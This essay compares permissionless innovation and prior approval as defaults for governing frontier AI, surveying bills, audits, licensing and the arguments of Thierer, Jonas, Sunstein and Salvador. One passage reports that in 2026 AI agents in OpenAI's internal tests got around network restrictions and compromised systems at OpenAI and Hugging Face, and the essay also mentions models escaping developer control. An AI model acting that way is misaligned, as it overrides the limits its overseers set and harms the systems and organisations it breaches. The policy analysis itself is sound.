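# Permissionless innovation and prior approval as governing philosophies for AI

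## Two defaults for governing new technology

Permissionless innovation is the principle that people may build and release new technology without official permission, and that the law deals with harms as they appear. Under prior approval, an activity or product may not go ahead until a public authority approves it. The United States uses both. Anyone there can release a phone app without asking the government, while a drug company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells a new medicine. For digital technology, permissionless innovation has been the American norm. In a 2020 essay for The Regulatory Review, *Will the White House's AI Policies Lead to Permissionless Innovation?*, Abigail Slater described it as the guiding principle of US technology regulation for over two decades.

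Each principle is a default, a rule that applies when no more specific rule does. Someone who favours permissionless innovation can still accept a ban on home-made nerve gas, and someone who wants prior approval for powerful artificial intelligence (AI) rarely wants it for spam filters. The two camps disagree about which default should apply to the most capable AI models and how much evidence should be needed to depart from it.

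### One model under each default

Suppose a company has trained a model that writes software well. The company's own tests show that the model is also good at finding security flaws that hackers could use to break into computers. The engineers have added safeguards that make the model refuse to help with attacks. They think the safeguards will work but cannot be sure.

Under permissionless innovation, the company releases the model to customers on Monday without needing outside approval. Thousands of businesses use it to repair flaws in their systems. In the spring, a criminal gang gets around the safeguards and uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital can then sue the company, prosecutors can pursue the gang, and a regulator can fine the company if it broke an existing rule. The company tightens the safeguards, and legislators who want a new law have a real case to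 study.

Under prior approval, the company sends an application and its test results to an agency, whose staff try to break the safeguards themselves and ask the company questions. Customers get the model only if the agency approves it, which may take a month or two years, or may never happen. The staff may well find the trick that the gang would have used, but until they finish, businesses can't use the model to repair their systems.

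An authority that decides in advance can wrongly approve something harmful, or wrongly reject or delay something safe. Permissionless innovation accepts some harmful releases and relies on correcting them later. This fails when harm is irreversible, meaning that later correction or compensation cannot undo it. If a cyberattack shuts down a hospital, for example, the hospital can recover its money but not a patient who died during the shutdown. The damage also depends on how well prepared the hospital is, and one with good backups and up-to-date software might lose only an afternoon. Writers on AI policy use "resilience" for society's ability to absorb, limit and repair harm, which they distinguish from preventing access to the technology.

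### When the rule acts, who must prove what, and who decides

The story bundles together three choices that a legislature can make separately.

Rules can differ in when they apply. Before-the-fact (*ex ante*) rules, such as approval requirements, bind before harm occurs. After-the-fact (*ex post*) rules respond to harm, through lawsuits or fines, for example. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a paper on a proposal to build AI systems that obey the law, covers both and suggests that a mixture would work best. It discusses an argument that after-the-fact penalties often fall short when the stakes are high, because unlawful conduct can be hard to detect and legal immunities can leave victims without a remedy. Before-the-fact rules don't necessarily block a release, though. A duty to publish a safety plan applies before any harm occurs, but a developer who has published one can release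 whatever it likes.

The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence and who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Who loses matters a great deal for a new AI model, because tests often leave room for doubt, as they did for the engineers above. If there is doubt, the model stays off the market when the company has to show that it is safe, but can be released when the government has to show that it is dangerous. The best-known position on the burden of proof is the precautionary principle. Its weak form holds that lack of full proof of harm is no reason to delay protection, and its strong form holds that the innovator must first show safety.

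A rule that applies before a model's release can put the burden of proof on the government. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes a draft bill of this kind that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has circulated in Congress. The Commerce Department could block a release only by asking a federal judge to halt the model. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion in losses or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and arise from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. If the judge were left in doubt, the developer could presumably release the model.

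Deadlines also shift the burden, though less visibly. The American AI Security Act, a House bill introduced on 10 November 2026, would make developers submit powerful models to the National Security Agency (NSA) before release. MeriTalk reported in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* (2026) that the agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and that the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. A backlog at the agency would therefore let models be released without a finished review, whereas under a statute without that clause it would keep them off the market.

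Finally, somebody has to decide, whether the developer, an outside auditor, an agency, a court or the legislature. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) puts the question of who decides ahead of the speed of development. It defines control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision, and prevent or interrupt it while that can still change the outcome. By that standard, outsiders have little control over most AI laboratories, because they can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. The paper adds that control over irreversible decisions requires somebody who can prevent them beforehand. This supports a veto of some kind but leaves open who should hold it. As a first step, the paper proposes that companies publish who inside can say no, which requires no regulator.

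### The instruments, from mildest to strictest

Seven instruments recur in proposals for governing AI. They are ordered here by how far each one takes the release decision away from the developer. The order does not reflect cost, since a firm might well fear an unlimited damages claim more than a quick approval.

Liability law makes those who cause harm pay for it afterwards. Usually the injured party has to show carelessness or a defect, but under strict liability, proof that the activity or product caused the harm can be enough. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), lists two bills in Congress that would create new grounds for holding the developers and operators of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) liable for hacking.

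Disclosure duties require a developer to report specified information to the public or the government, such as its safety plan, its test results and any serious accident. The developer still decides whether to release a system, but it does so knowing that customers, journalists and lawyers will read what it discloses.

In an independent audit, outsiders check whether a developer's safety claims are true. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to have deep access to non-public information, because much of what matters about a model is legitimately confidential and takes an expert to interpret. They grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the top level an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but the two highest levels are not yet feasible. A company can ignore a bad report unless a law or contract attaches consequences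 to it. American companies are accepting audits voluntarily for now. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026 that includes an external auditor for each company, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). They have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

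Early government access lets an agency test a model before customers get it. The American version is voluntary and lasts up to 30 days, under the White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It is not a form of approval, because the government cannot veto a release. If the testers find something alarming, they can warn the developer, ask for a delay and protect the government's own networks, but the developer may still release the model when the period ends. The Congressional Research Service also points out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that major developers may decline to take part in a voluntary scheme and that the review may be too short to find the danger.

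Under per-release approval, a developer may not put a model on the market until a regulator has approved that particular model. Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, argues that the regulator should base its decision on experiments that demonstrate safety, as with aircraft. A manufacturer may sell a new type of plane only after prototypes have undergone tests that it designed with the Federal Aviation Administration. The American AI Security Act comes close to this approach because developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, but its missed-deadline clause makes it less strict than the aviation process.

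Developer licensing applies the permission to the company instead of the product. A company without a licence may not do that kind of work, and if the authority withdraws the licence, the company must stop everything it does under it. Writers use the term loosely. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, for instance, treat licensing and certification as parts of a single approval system, and newspapers often write "licensing" when they mean approval of a model.

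A ban forbids an activity regardless of who does it or how good their evidence is. A temporary ban may precede a licensing system. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence exists to oversee it. The department would then license laboratories and authorise advanced work, according to The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* (2026).

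The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, does not fit neatly on this scale. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", as Crowell & Moring describe it. Developers would not need approval before releasing a model, but an official could still block it. The bill's default is permissionless innovation, because the model goes out if the government does nothing.

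### What the permission is for

A rule that requires permission must also specify which act needs it. There are four main candidates, and they usually happen in order for a given model.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches how control over training, the computation that produces a model, might grow. Companies would begin by notifying the government of large training runs. Later they would submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those already required for nuclear plants. Eventually a regulator might have to approve certain runs in advance, as regulators do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Salvador would require authorisation for any run above a set amount of computation, partly because a model is worth stealing as soon as it exists.

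Internal use is anything a developer does with a model before, or without, offering it to anyone else. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A rule that covered only public release would not have applied to these tests. Internal use is also hard to police, and Salvador counts unsanctioned internal deployment among the main obstacles to an approval system.

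Customers usually use a released model by sending requests to the developer's computers, where it runs. The developer can watch for misuse, change the safeguards or switch the model off, so a regulator that approves such a release can later reverse its decision.

Openly publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make the model run, is different. The weights fit in what amounts to a single computer file. Salvador notes that whoever has the file is in practically the same position as if they had trained the model, without the expense. Once strangers have downloaded it, neither the developer nor a government can recall it. Permission to publish weights is therefore close to irrevocable, and rules applied after the fact can do much less.

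In the United States, free speech law also applies to any rule about publishing. American courts strongly disfavour prior restraints, which are official bans imposed before publication. Mark and Scher think that model weights probably do not count as protected speech, because they instruct a machine and do not convey ideas between people, but that the algorithms researchers write and discuss probably do. The courts have not settled the question.

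### Frontier AI

Most current proposals would apply only to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Brundage and colleagues include models no more than a year behind the state of the art. A model that needed permission at launch could therefore fall outside the category two years later, even though it is just as capable. That may be sensible if defences have caught up by then, but otherwise it leaves a gap.

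Legislators need a measurable criterion for deciding which AI models or developers to regulate, and each criterion covers a different group. Salvador uses the amount of computation that goes into training, and concedes that the threshold may also cover safe models. The framework behind Anthropic's draft bill also considers company size. It would cover a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, which exempts small firms whatever their models can do. Under the executive order, the director of the NSA decides which models count, based on a classified test of their hacking abilities.

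### The position in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act mixes the two approaches. It bans some uses and requires checks before sale for high-risk systems, but lets developers launch most other AI without approval. In the United States, no act of Congress requires a developer to obtain approval for a model. Bills that would change this are pending. Representative Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author, was reworking that bill in November, and her Republican co-author had yet to accept the changes, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The June executive order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. Ten days after the president signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to withdraw both from all its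 customers, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (2026). The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that this and later episodes amount to de facto licensing, in which a release depends on official consent although no law requires it.

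## The case for permissionless innovation

### From internet policy to a general principle

The American version of permissionless innovation began as internet policy. In The Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, published in 1997, the Clinton administration called for private companies to lead and for the internet to develop as "a market driven arena not a regulated industry". Where government had to act, its rules for commerce should be simple and predictable. Congress had taken a similar approach in 1996 with Section 230, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. In 1998 it barred discriminatory taxes on the internet.

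*Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2016) gives these decisions much of the credit for the growth of the American internet. Adam Thierer wrote it at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. He also cites Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, who credits permissionless innovation with the network's economic benefits. The internet is an open platform, so entrepreneurs can try out new services without first getting a regulator's approval.

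The philosopher Max More stated a similar idea without tying it to the internet. Under his "proactionary principle", policymakers should protect the freedom to innovate "while thinking and planning intelligently for collateral effects". In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), an essay for the Technology Liberation Front, Thierer treats the principle as another name for permissionless innovation.

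Thierer defines permissionless innovation as the idea that "experimentation with new technologies and business models should generally be permitted by ...". Anyone who wants a restriction must make a compelling case that the invention will bring serious harm to society. Permissionless innovation in this sense is a rule about the burden of proof, and ordinary law still applies.

His book applies the default to drones, driverless cars, 3-D printing and medical devices as well as software, because he sees no reason to confine it to the information sector. This is a large step from the 1997 Framework, which dealt with commerce, since a failed experiment in commerce mostly loses money, while a failed drone can injure someone.

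### Why defenders expect the gains to exceed the harms

The argument starts from the difficulty of predicting how a technology will be used. Thierer gives the example of big data, where many services people now take for granted exist because somebody found a new use for data a company already had. An official who rules on an application sees only the uses the applicant has thought of. Harms are hard to predict too, so rules written in advance can miss the problems that occur and guard against others that never would have. Thierer takes much of this from the economist Friedrich Hayek and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who both stressed how little a planner can know beforehand.

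The benefits that a rule prevents are also hard to see. Until the early 1990s the US government barred commercial use of the internet. A 1982 handbook from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that sending electronic mail for profit over the ARPAnet, the internet's predecessor, was "both anti-social and illegal". Nobody complained about losing online shops because nobody could point to the ones the ban had prevented. Thierer thinks American medicine has the same problem. He quotes Tim Chang, a venture capitalist who had never backed a company that needed FDA approval. Patients who might have used such companies' products cannot know what they missed.

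Averted disasters are just as invisible, though. If an agency keeps a dangerous drug off the market, the people the drug would have killed don't know they were spared. Thierer has good reason to think that officials will undercount the harm caused by delay, but this doesn't mean that delay does more harm than it prevents.

He also argues that people adapt, citing a series of scares that passed. In 1890 Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis called for the regulation of public photography in a famous essay on privacy law. People instead developed etiquette about when to point a camera at somebody, and cameras became part of ordinary life. When Google launched its email service, Gmail, in 2004, some privacy advocates wanted to stop it from matching advertisements to the words in people's messages. By 2012 the service had 425 million users. Thierer describes a cycle in which people resist a technology,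 gradually adjust to it, and then come to rely on it.

Almost all of these cases concern privacy, manners or culture. People had years to adjust, and harms such as an embarrassing photograph aren't fatal. Thierer acknowledges the objection that something worse might happen next time, and replies that people learned a great deal by living through earlier disruptions. That reply holds when people can still use what they learned, but it has much less force against the irreversible harms that worry supporters of prior approval.

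### How existing law would deal with AI

Defenders of permissionless innovation also say that the law already covers most of the harms that do occur. Thierer lists injury lawsuits, class actions, contract law, consumer protection, and many agencies' power to recall products. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, makes the fullest case for this claim in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He thinks that changes to the law in response to new technology should be "rare, modest, and general", and he works through three problems that AI seems to make new.

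Defamation by a chatbot is one example. OpenAI's ChatGPT wrongly stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Dickinson argues that such cases don't require a new statute, even though no human wrote the sentence, because defamation law has never required a human author. The test is whether the defendant published a damaging falsehood and was at least careless about it. In a 1983 Georgia case, a phone company faced liability because its directory had printed a garage's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". A chatbot's maker could likewise be liable for a defective design, or for leaving a falsehood in place after learning of it.

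Misleading websites are an even easier case. If an online shop shows a countdown for a sale that never ends, fraud law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over "unfair or deceptive acts" already apply.

Self-driving cars are a harder case. Suppose a car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and hits another vehicle. The victim normally has to show that somebody was careless or that the design was defective, but the cause may lie in a neural network that nobody can fully explain. Dickinson admits that the usual ways of finding fault falter here. But courts can hold a manufacturer liable without proof of fault, as they already do for manufacturing defects. They can also presume carelessness when an accident is of a kind that rarely happens without it, which leaves the defendant to prove otherwise. In litigation over Toyota cars that accelerated by themselves, a federal court let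 the case proceed although the plaintiffs' expert could not identify the exact software fault. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposes comparing an AI system's safety record with the average for all the humans and machines that do the same task.

This is a strong answer for ordinary accidents. In all three examples, though, an identifiable victim survives to sue, or leaves relatives who can, and the defendant can afford to pay. Neither is certain after a biological attack or a power grid failure. For accidents in which nobody can prove fault, Dickinson recommends private insurance. Insurers can cover car crashes because crashes are numerous and mostly independent of one another. A disaster that hits everyone at once could bankrupt the insurer as well.

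Dickinson's example of the lift also proves less than he wants. Early lifts fell when their ropes frayed, and in 1854 Elisha Otis publicly demonstrated his safety brake by standing on a raised platform while an assistant cut the rope. Courts then applied the ordinary duty of reasonable care to lifts, and legislatures added detailed statutes, some of them silly. Minnesota, for example, required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Dickinson takes this as a warning against laws written for one technology. But other statutes of the period required safety clutches and automatic doors, and he gives no evidence that lawsuits alone would have made lifts as safe.

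Section 230 is a problem for advocates of permissionless innovation. They argue that lawsuits make prior approval unnecessary, but Section 230 takes away the victim's right to sue in many cases. Thierer nonetheless doubts that today's internet would exist without it. Dickinson is more consistent. He objects to Section 230 as a technology-specific law because it shields online businesses from claims that offline businesses still face. His argument therefore doesn't support giving AI companies both freedom to release and immunity from lawsuits.

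### Who pays for new rules

Dickinson's other objection to technology-specific laws is that large companies end up shaping them. Lawmakers need technical advice, and the companies that can give it benefit from rules they can meet more easily than their rivals can. He describes how California passed its 2018 privacy act in a hurry to head off a stricter ballot measure, and how lobbyists helped soften the text. In its own impact assessment, the state expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the compliance costs. When Mississippi required social networks to check users' ages, Bluesky, a small competitor to the big platforms, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon, another small network, said it lacked the means to comply.

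Defenders of permissionless innovation made a related complaint about the federal reviews of AI models in 2026, arguing that an unexplained delay does the most damage to small companies and to developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. A large laboratory can keep selling its older models while officials examine the new one. A start-up with a single product may have no income until the review ends, and if officials give no reasons, it won't know what to fix or what to tell its investors. A developer of an open model also can't use the usual compromise of a limited release to trusted customers, because any of them could copy the weights.

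The complaint is strongest against reviews without published criteria or a deadline, and weaker against the short, voluntary testing in the June 2026 executive order. Lawmakers can also exempt small firms, as Anthropic's draft bill does.

### Innocent until proven guilty

In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, Thierer tells lawmakers that they must choose a default for most AI systems. He argues that the precautionary principle treats AI innovations as guilty until proven innocent, while permissionless innovation does the reverse. He adds that an American "innovation cage" would help China, but accepts that some AI risks will need safeguards.

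The comparison with a criminal trial is older than the debate about AI. The journalist Ronald Bailey used it against the precautionary principle in 1999, and by 2003 it had appeared in the title of an article in a plant science journal.

The analogy between permissionless innovation and the presumption of innocence describes well who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, but it needs more support as an argument. Courts presume innocence because most people think that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. A regulator who refuses permission restricts the company but does not imprison anybody. Whether blocking a safe product is also worse than releasing a harmful one depends on the product. It probably is for a photo-editing program, but for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, releasing a harmful product could easily be the worse mistake.

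Thierer (2013), an earlier law-journal article on what Thierer calls "technopanics", gives a further reason for putting the burden of proof on the regulator. He argues that no innovator can prove the absence of harm, while a critic can always describe some theoretical harm. If innovators had to prove their products harmless, nothing new would be allowed.

### Does the tradition caricature precaution?

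The critics Rosner and Bakir object that the tradition caricatures precaution, and Thierer's own writing gives them some support. His book describes the precautionary principle as the belief that innovations should wait until their developers "can prove that they will not cause any harm". Real approval systems require much less. The FDA regularly approves medicines with known side effects when it judges that the benefits are greater. Thierer quotes the Wingspread Statement, from a 1998 conference in Wisconsin, as the classic formulation of the principle. The sentence he quotes calls for precautionary measures even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and such a measure could be as mild as a warning label. The statement also places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, but meeting that burden requires much less than proving that no harm could ever occur.

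The best reply is that the weak form of precaution hardly conflicts with permissionless innovation. Thierer could accept it and still support letting companies release their products with warnings attached. Keeping an unproven product off the market requires something closer to the strong form, which is the form Thierer attacks. He also never claimed that precaution is always wrong. In his book, he calls permissionless innovation "not an absolutist position", and he has tried to say when it should give way.

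### Thierer's ladder of responses

The 2013 article arranges the possible responses to a technological risk on a ladder, from the strictest to the mildest.

| Response | What it involves | Thierer's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Banning a product or suppressing a technology | Most people may not own uranium |
| Anticipatory regulation | Controlling how people use a technology, short of a ban | Licences, administrative rules, restrictive default settings |
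| Resilience | Preparing people and institutions for the risk | Education, labelling, transparency, tools that let users protect themselves |
| Adaptation | Learning to live with the risk through experience and social norms | Hammers, knives, saws and rope |

People can buy a hammer without a permit, even though hammers can break fingers and people have killed with them. Society expects people to learn how to use a hammer and accepts some injuries. Uranium is at the opposite extreme because its unrestricted use could kill a great many people. Thierer thinks most real disputes are about whether to choose anticipatory regulation or resilience, and he usually prefers resilience. He does not object to private caution. A family that bans a website at home can change its mind next week, whereas a national ban stops everyone from finding out whether a milder measure would have worked.

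Most measures in AI proposals fit somewhere on this ladder. Requiring approval for each release and licensing developers are both anticipatory regulation, while a duty to publish test results is largely a resilience measure. Lawsuits have no place of their own on the ladder, which is odd given how much advocates of permissionless innovation expect from them.

### When Thierer accepts precaution

The 2016 edition of the book has a new section on when to regulate in advance, because readers of the first edition kept asking. Thierer writes that a new technology could require "at least a light version of the precautionary principle" when it threatens tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic harm. In an accompanying table, he adds that the harm should be highly probable, and that precaution generally makes no sense when the harm is improbable, psychological, distant, reversible or trivial.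 Even when a harm seems to meet the criteria for precaution, he thinks policymakers should still compare the benefits and costs of a rule, check whether it would create new dangers, and consider solutions other than regulation. He also allows for more caution with technologies such as human cloning, which raise moral questions about what it means to be human.

The 2022 essay on AI restates the test with "or" in place of "and". It says the most extreme controls should apply only when harms are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb", so a single item on the list might be enough. His examples suggest that he applies the test loosely. He says that autonomous weapons meet it, and that some police uses of algorithmic profiling may already meet it. Police profiling can seriously harm the people it singles out, but it isn't a catastrophe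 in the way a nuclear explosion is.

He does not extend the exception to AI in general, and he writes in the essay that the vast majority of AI technologies are nothing like a hand grenade or a ticking bomb. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on "giant" AI systems. Thierer's blog post about the letter appears under the heading *Technopanics & the Precautionary Principle*.

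### Could the exception cover frontier AI?

Frontier AI meets some of the conditions more clearly than others. A cyberattack on a hospital or the release of a dangerous virus would be tangible, the deaths would be irreversible, and either event could be catastrophic if large enough. Immediacy has become easier to argue since OpenAI's agents compromised some of Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but it showed that current models can do real damage outside the laboratory.

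Thierer's requirement that a harm be highly probable is the main obstacle to restricting a model in advance. Suppose testers estimate a 1 in 200 chance that a model will help somebody start a pandemic that kills a million people. That harm is not highly probable, so the company may release the model. But the benefit-cost analysis that Thierer also requires would count 5,000 expected deaths against the release, and very few products have benefits that outweigh that. His two requirements can therefore give opposite answers in the cases that worry people most about frontier AI.

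His own example of uranium also fails the probability condition, at least for any single owner. Most buyers would never try to build a weapon, but governments restrict uranium because a few might and the result would be unbearable. If that is a good enough reason for uranium, a low probability can't by itself rule out precaution for an AI model.

Thierer has two good replies. First, people who imagine a terrible outcome tend to ignore how unlikely it is, and nobody can accurately measure a figure like 1 in 200. Second, the precaution can also be dangerous. He quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's warning against averting one catastrophe by steps that risk another. Holding back a model that finds security flaws, for instance, also keeps it from the people who repair them. Uranium offers ordinary buyers no comparable benefit, so restricting it is much easier to justify.

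These replies are strong arguments against requiring approval for every frontier model. They are weaker against a rule aimed at one specific danger, such as practical help with making a biological weapon, since most customers would lose little if a model could not provide that help. Thierer's exception could reasonably cover publishing the weights of a model that does provide it, because nobody can recall the file afterwards. The exception gives less support to requiring permission when the company keeps the model on its own computers, refuses dangerous requests and can switch the model off.

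## The case for prior approval

Thierer allows precaution as an exception, for catastrophic and irreversible harms. Supporters of prior approval begin their argument with those harms. Much of their reasoning goes back to the philosopher Hans Jonas, whose book *The Imperative of Responsibility* came out in German in 1979 and in English in 1984.

### Jonas on gambling with the future

Jonas thought older moral theories suited a world where people's actions had mostly local and short-lived effects. Nuclear weapons, pollution and genetic engineering can harm people who will live centuries from now, and those people cannot complain or vote. He therefore proposed a duty to act in ways "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". Actions that let humanity survive but left people unable to take responsibility for anything would also breach this duty, because he did not count such a life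 as "genuine".

Because nobody can reliably predict the long-term effects of a new technology, Jonas argued that a forecast of harm should carry more weight than a forecast of benefit when the stakes are this high. He reasoned that evolution moves in small steps and can absorb countless mistakes, while technology moves in large steps and may leave no time for correction. He also thought people are freer to refuse a technology at the start than after it has gathered momentum. On this view, Thierer's cycle of resistance, adjustment and reliance is less reassuring, because people who rely on something find it hard to give up even after it proves dangerous.

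Jonas accepted that ordinary life involves putting other people at some risk, as every driver does. But he argued that nobody may stake everything other people have in order to make life better, because people can live without the improvement. He allowed a total gamble only to avert a supreme evil, as when a statesman risks the nation's existence in a war against an enemy who would destroy it.

On this view, faster economic growth or cheaper software would not justify even a small chance of human extinction. Jonas's exception for averting evil is harder to limit. A laboratory that says it must build powerful AI before a less careful rival does is invoking that exception, and whether it may do so depends on whether it is right about the need. His argument also covers only threats to humanity as a whole, so it offers little guidance on a cyberattack that shuts down one hospital. He proposed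 no agency to grant or refuse permission.

### The weak form and the strong form

Governments adopted a milder idea in 1992, at the United Nations conference on environment and development in Rio de Janeiro. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". States are expected to take this approach according to their capabilities, and the declaration is not a binding treaty.

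This is the weak form of the precautionary principle. It removes one excuse for waiting, but a government can still decline to act because a measure costs too much or the threatened damage is minor. It also doesn't require the innovator to prove anything.

The Wingspread Statement, written by a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental activists, goes further. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, without requiring that the harm be serious or irreversible, and it doesn't mention cost. It places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity and calls for an open and democratic process that includes the people who might be harmed. That process must consider a full range of alternatives, including not going ahead.

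Suppose testers cannot tell whether a new model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Under the Rio wording, the government could act without waiting for proof, for instance by requiring the developer to add a filter and report attempted misuse. The developer could still release the model. Under the Wingspread wording, the developer would have to resolve the doubt, and on a strict reading it could not release the model until it did.

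Prior approval takes its burden of proof from the strong form of the precautionary principle, but a law can soften that burden by specifying how much proof is enough. An agency might require certainty, a reasonable assurance of safety, or evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks. Two laws that both put the burden on the developer could therefore treat the same model very differently.

### Sunstein's objection

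Sunstein accepts the weak form but argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form is useless because it gives no direction. In his view, every available option, including regulation and doing nothing, carries some risk of harm, so the principle, applied consistently, forbids them all. If the government must stop any activity that might cause harm, it must block a new drug that might have side effects, but it must also allow the drug, because patients might die without it. This objection differs from the common one that the principle leans too far towards safety.

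The same difficulty arises with a model that finds security flaws, because releasing it or withholding it could each cause harm. Sunstein argues that people think the precautionary principle gives an answer only because they overlook some of the risks. They notice dangers that come easily to mind, and they feel a new loss more keenly than a missed benefit.

Defenders can reply that the principle puts the burden on the person who wants to do something new, not on the official who might stop it. That removes the contradiction, but it assumes what the defenders need to show, that harm from a new product is worse than harm from its absence.

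A better reply limits the precautionary principle to catastrophic or irreversible harm. The principle would then not forbid most regulation, because the harm regulation causes, such as a month's delay to a phone app, is rarely catastrophic. Sunstein himself proposes an "anti-catastrophe principle" for potentially catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can assign. He still wants regulators to choose the cheapest effective precaution and to check whether it would create a catastrophic risk of its own.

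The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defines the limits more exactly in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), adapting conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice. He argues that avoiding the worst outcome makes sense when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about the gains they would give up, and have only other options with unacceptable outcomes. The feared outcome must also be realistic, so a fanciful disaster can't justify a ban. Gardiner's version answers part of Thierer's case, because Thierer wants a harm to be highly probable before the government acts in advance, while Gardiner treats the lack of reliable probabilities as a reason for caution.

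Frontier AI may not meet the condition about gains. Few people would miss a model's ability to explain how to make a virus more contagious, so the principle supports withholding that ability. But many people would care a great deal about losing a model that speeds up medical research. Delay can also lead to catastrophe, just as approval can, for example if a long delay at home let a hostile government build the most powerful systems first. Sunstein's problem then returns, and supporters of approval also have to compare the two dangers. They have one advantage in that an agency can soon reverse a refusal, while nobody can recall published weights. Even so, some harm from delay is permanent, because patients may die while waiting.

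### How approval makes a company produce evidence

The precautionary principle assigns the burden of proving safety, and approval regulation gives the company a reason to meet it. In *An FDA for AI? Pitfalls and Plausibility of Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist known for his history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a minimum amount of experimentation combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results.

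Under prior approval, a company loses money every month it can't sell a model it has spent a fortune on, so it has a strong reason to run whatever tests the agency wants. Without an approval requirement, testing can work against the company, since a worrying result gives future plaintiffs evidence that it knew of the danger. An agency removes this incentive to avoid testing by refusing to decide until the tests are done. This matters more for AI than for most products, because developers know far more about their models than officials or customers do.

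*Certified Safe*, also from 2024, contains the most detailed plan for applying this to AI. Salvador puts checkpoints before, during and after training. A company that wants to train a large enough model first needs a training authorisation. In its application, the company describes the model, gives a timetable and estimates how the model's abilities will grow. The regulator verifies the agreed safety and security measures before training starts.

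While the model trains under monitoring, the regulator and the company write a "certification basis", a list of requirements for legal release. The company plans an experiment to test each requirement. One requirement might be that the model gives a beginner no useful help in making a pathogen. The company could recruit beginners, give the model to half of them, and compare how far the two groups get on a harmless substitute task. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results against the list.

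If the model passes, the regulator issues a "deployment card" that states the conditions for releasing it and gives instructions for keeping it safe afterwards. The regulator can also refuse approval or approve the model only for use on the developer's own computers. Because the permission has conditions, the regulator can withdraw it if the company breaks them or a new danger appears.

The early checkpoints can give a regulator a warning it would miss if it saw only finished models. If a company predicts that its model will reach a certain ability by the middle of training, and the model gets there in the first week, the regulator learns that forecasts for the rest of the run are unreliable. It can then step in before there is a finished model to steal or to use inside the company.

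Salvador expected the approach to suit frontier AI because few companies could afford to train such models and they all followed a similar process. He conceded that much of the groundwork was missing, including better tests, a definition of "ready for release", and ways for governments to track large computing runs. Aircraft regulators can check whether a wing bears a certain load, and AI regulators would need equally clear tests for deception or escape from human control. If the requirements omitted the one ability that made a model dangerous, the regulator would certify it anyway.

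### Where the model from medicine fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful than Salvador. They concluded that prior approval would suit frontier AI poorly if lawmakers applied it simplistically, and identified four areas where the fit is weak.

One difficulty with prior approval is defining the product. A drug is a fixed compound with a stated use, but a developer can retrain an AI model, connect it to new tools or update it every few weeks. The system an agency approves in March may not be the one people use in June. If every update needs fresh approval, the agency will receive more applications than it can handle, and if none does, the original approval will soon mean little.

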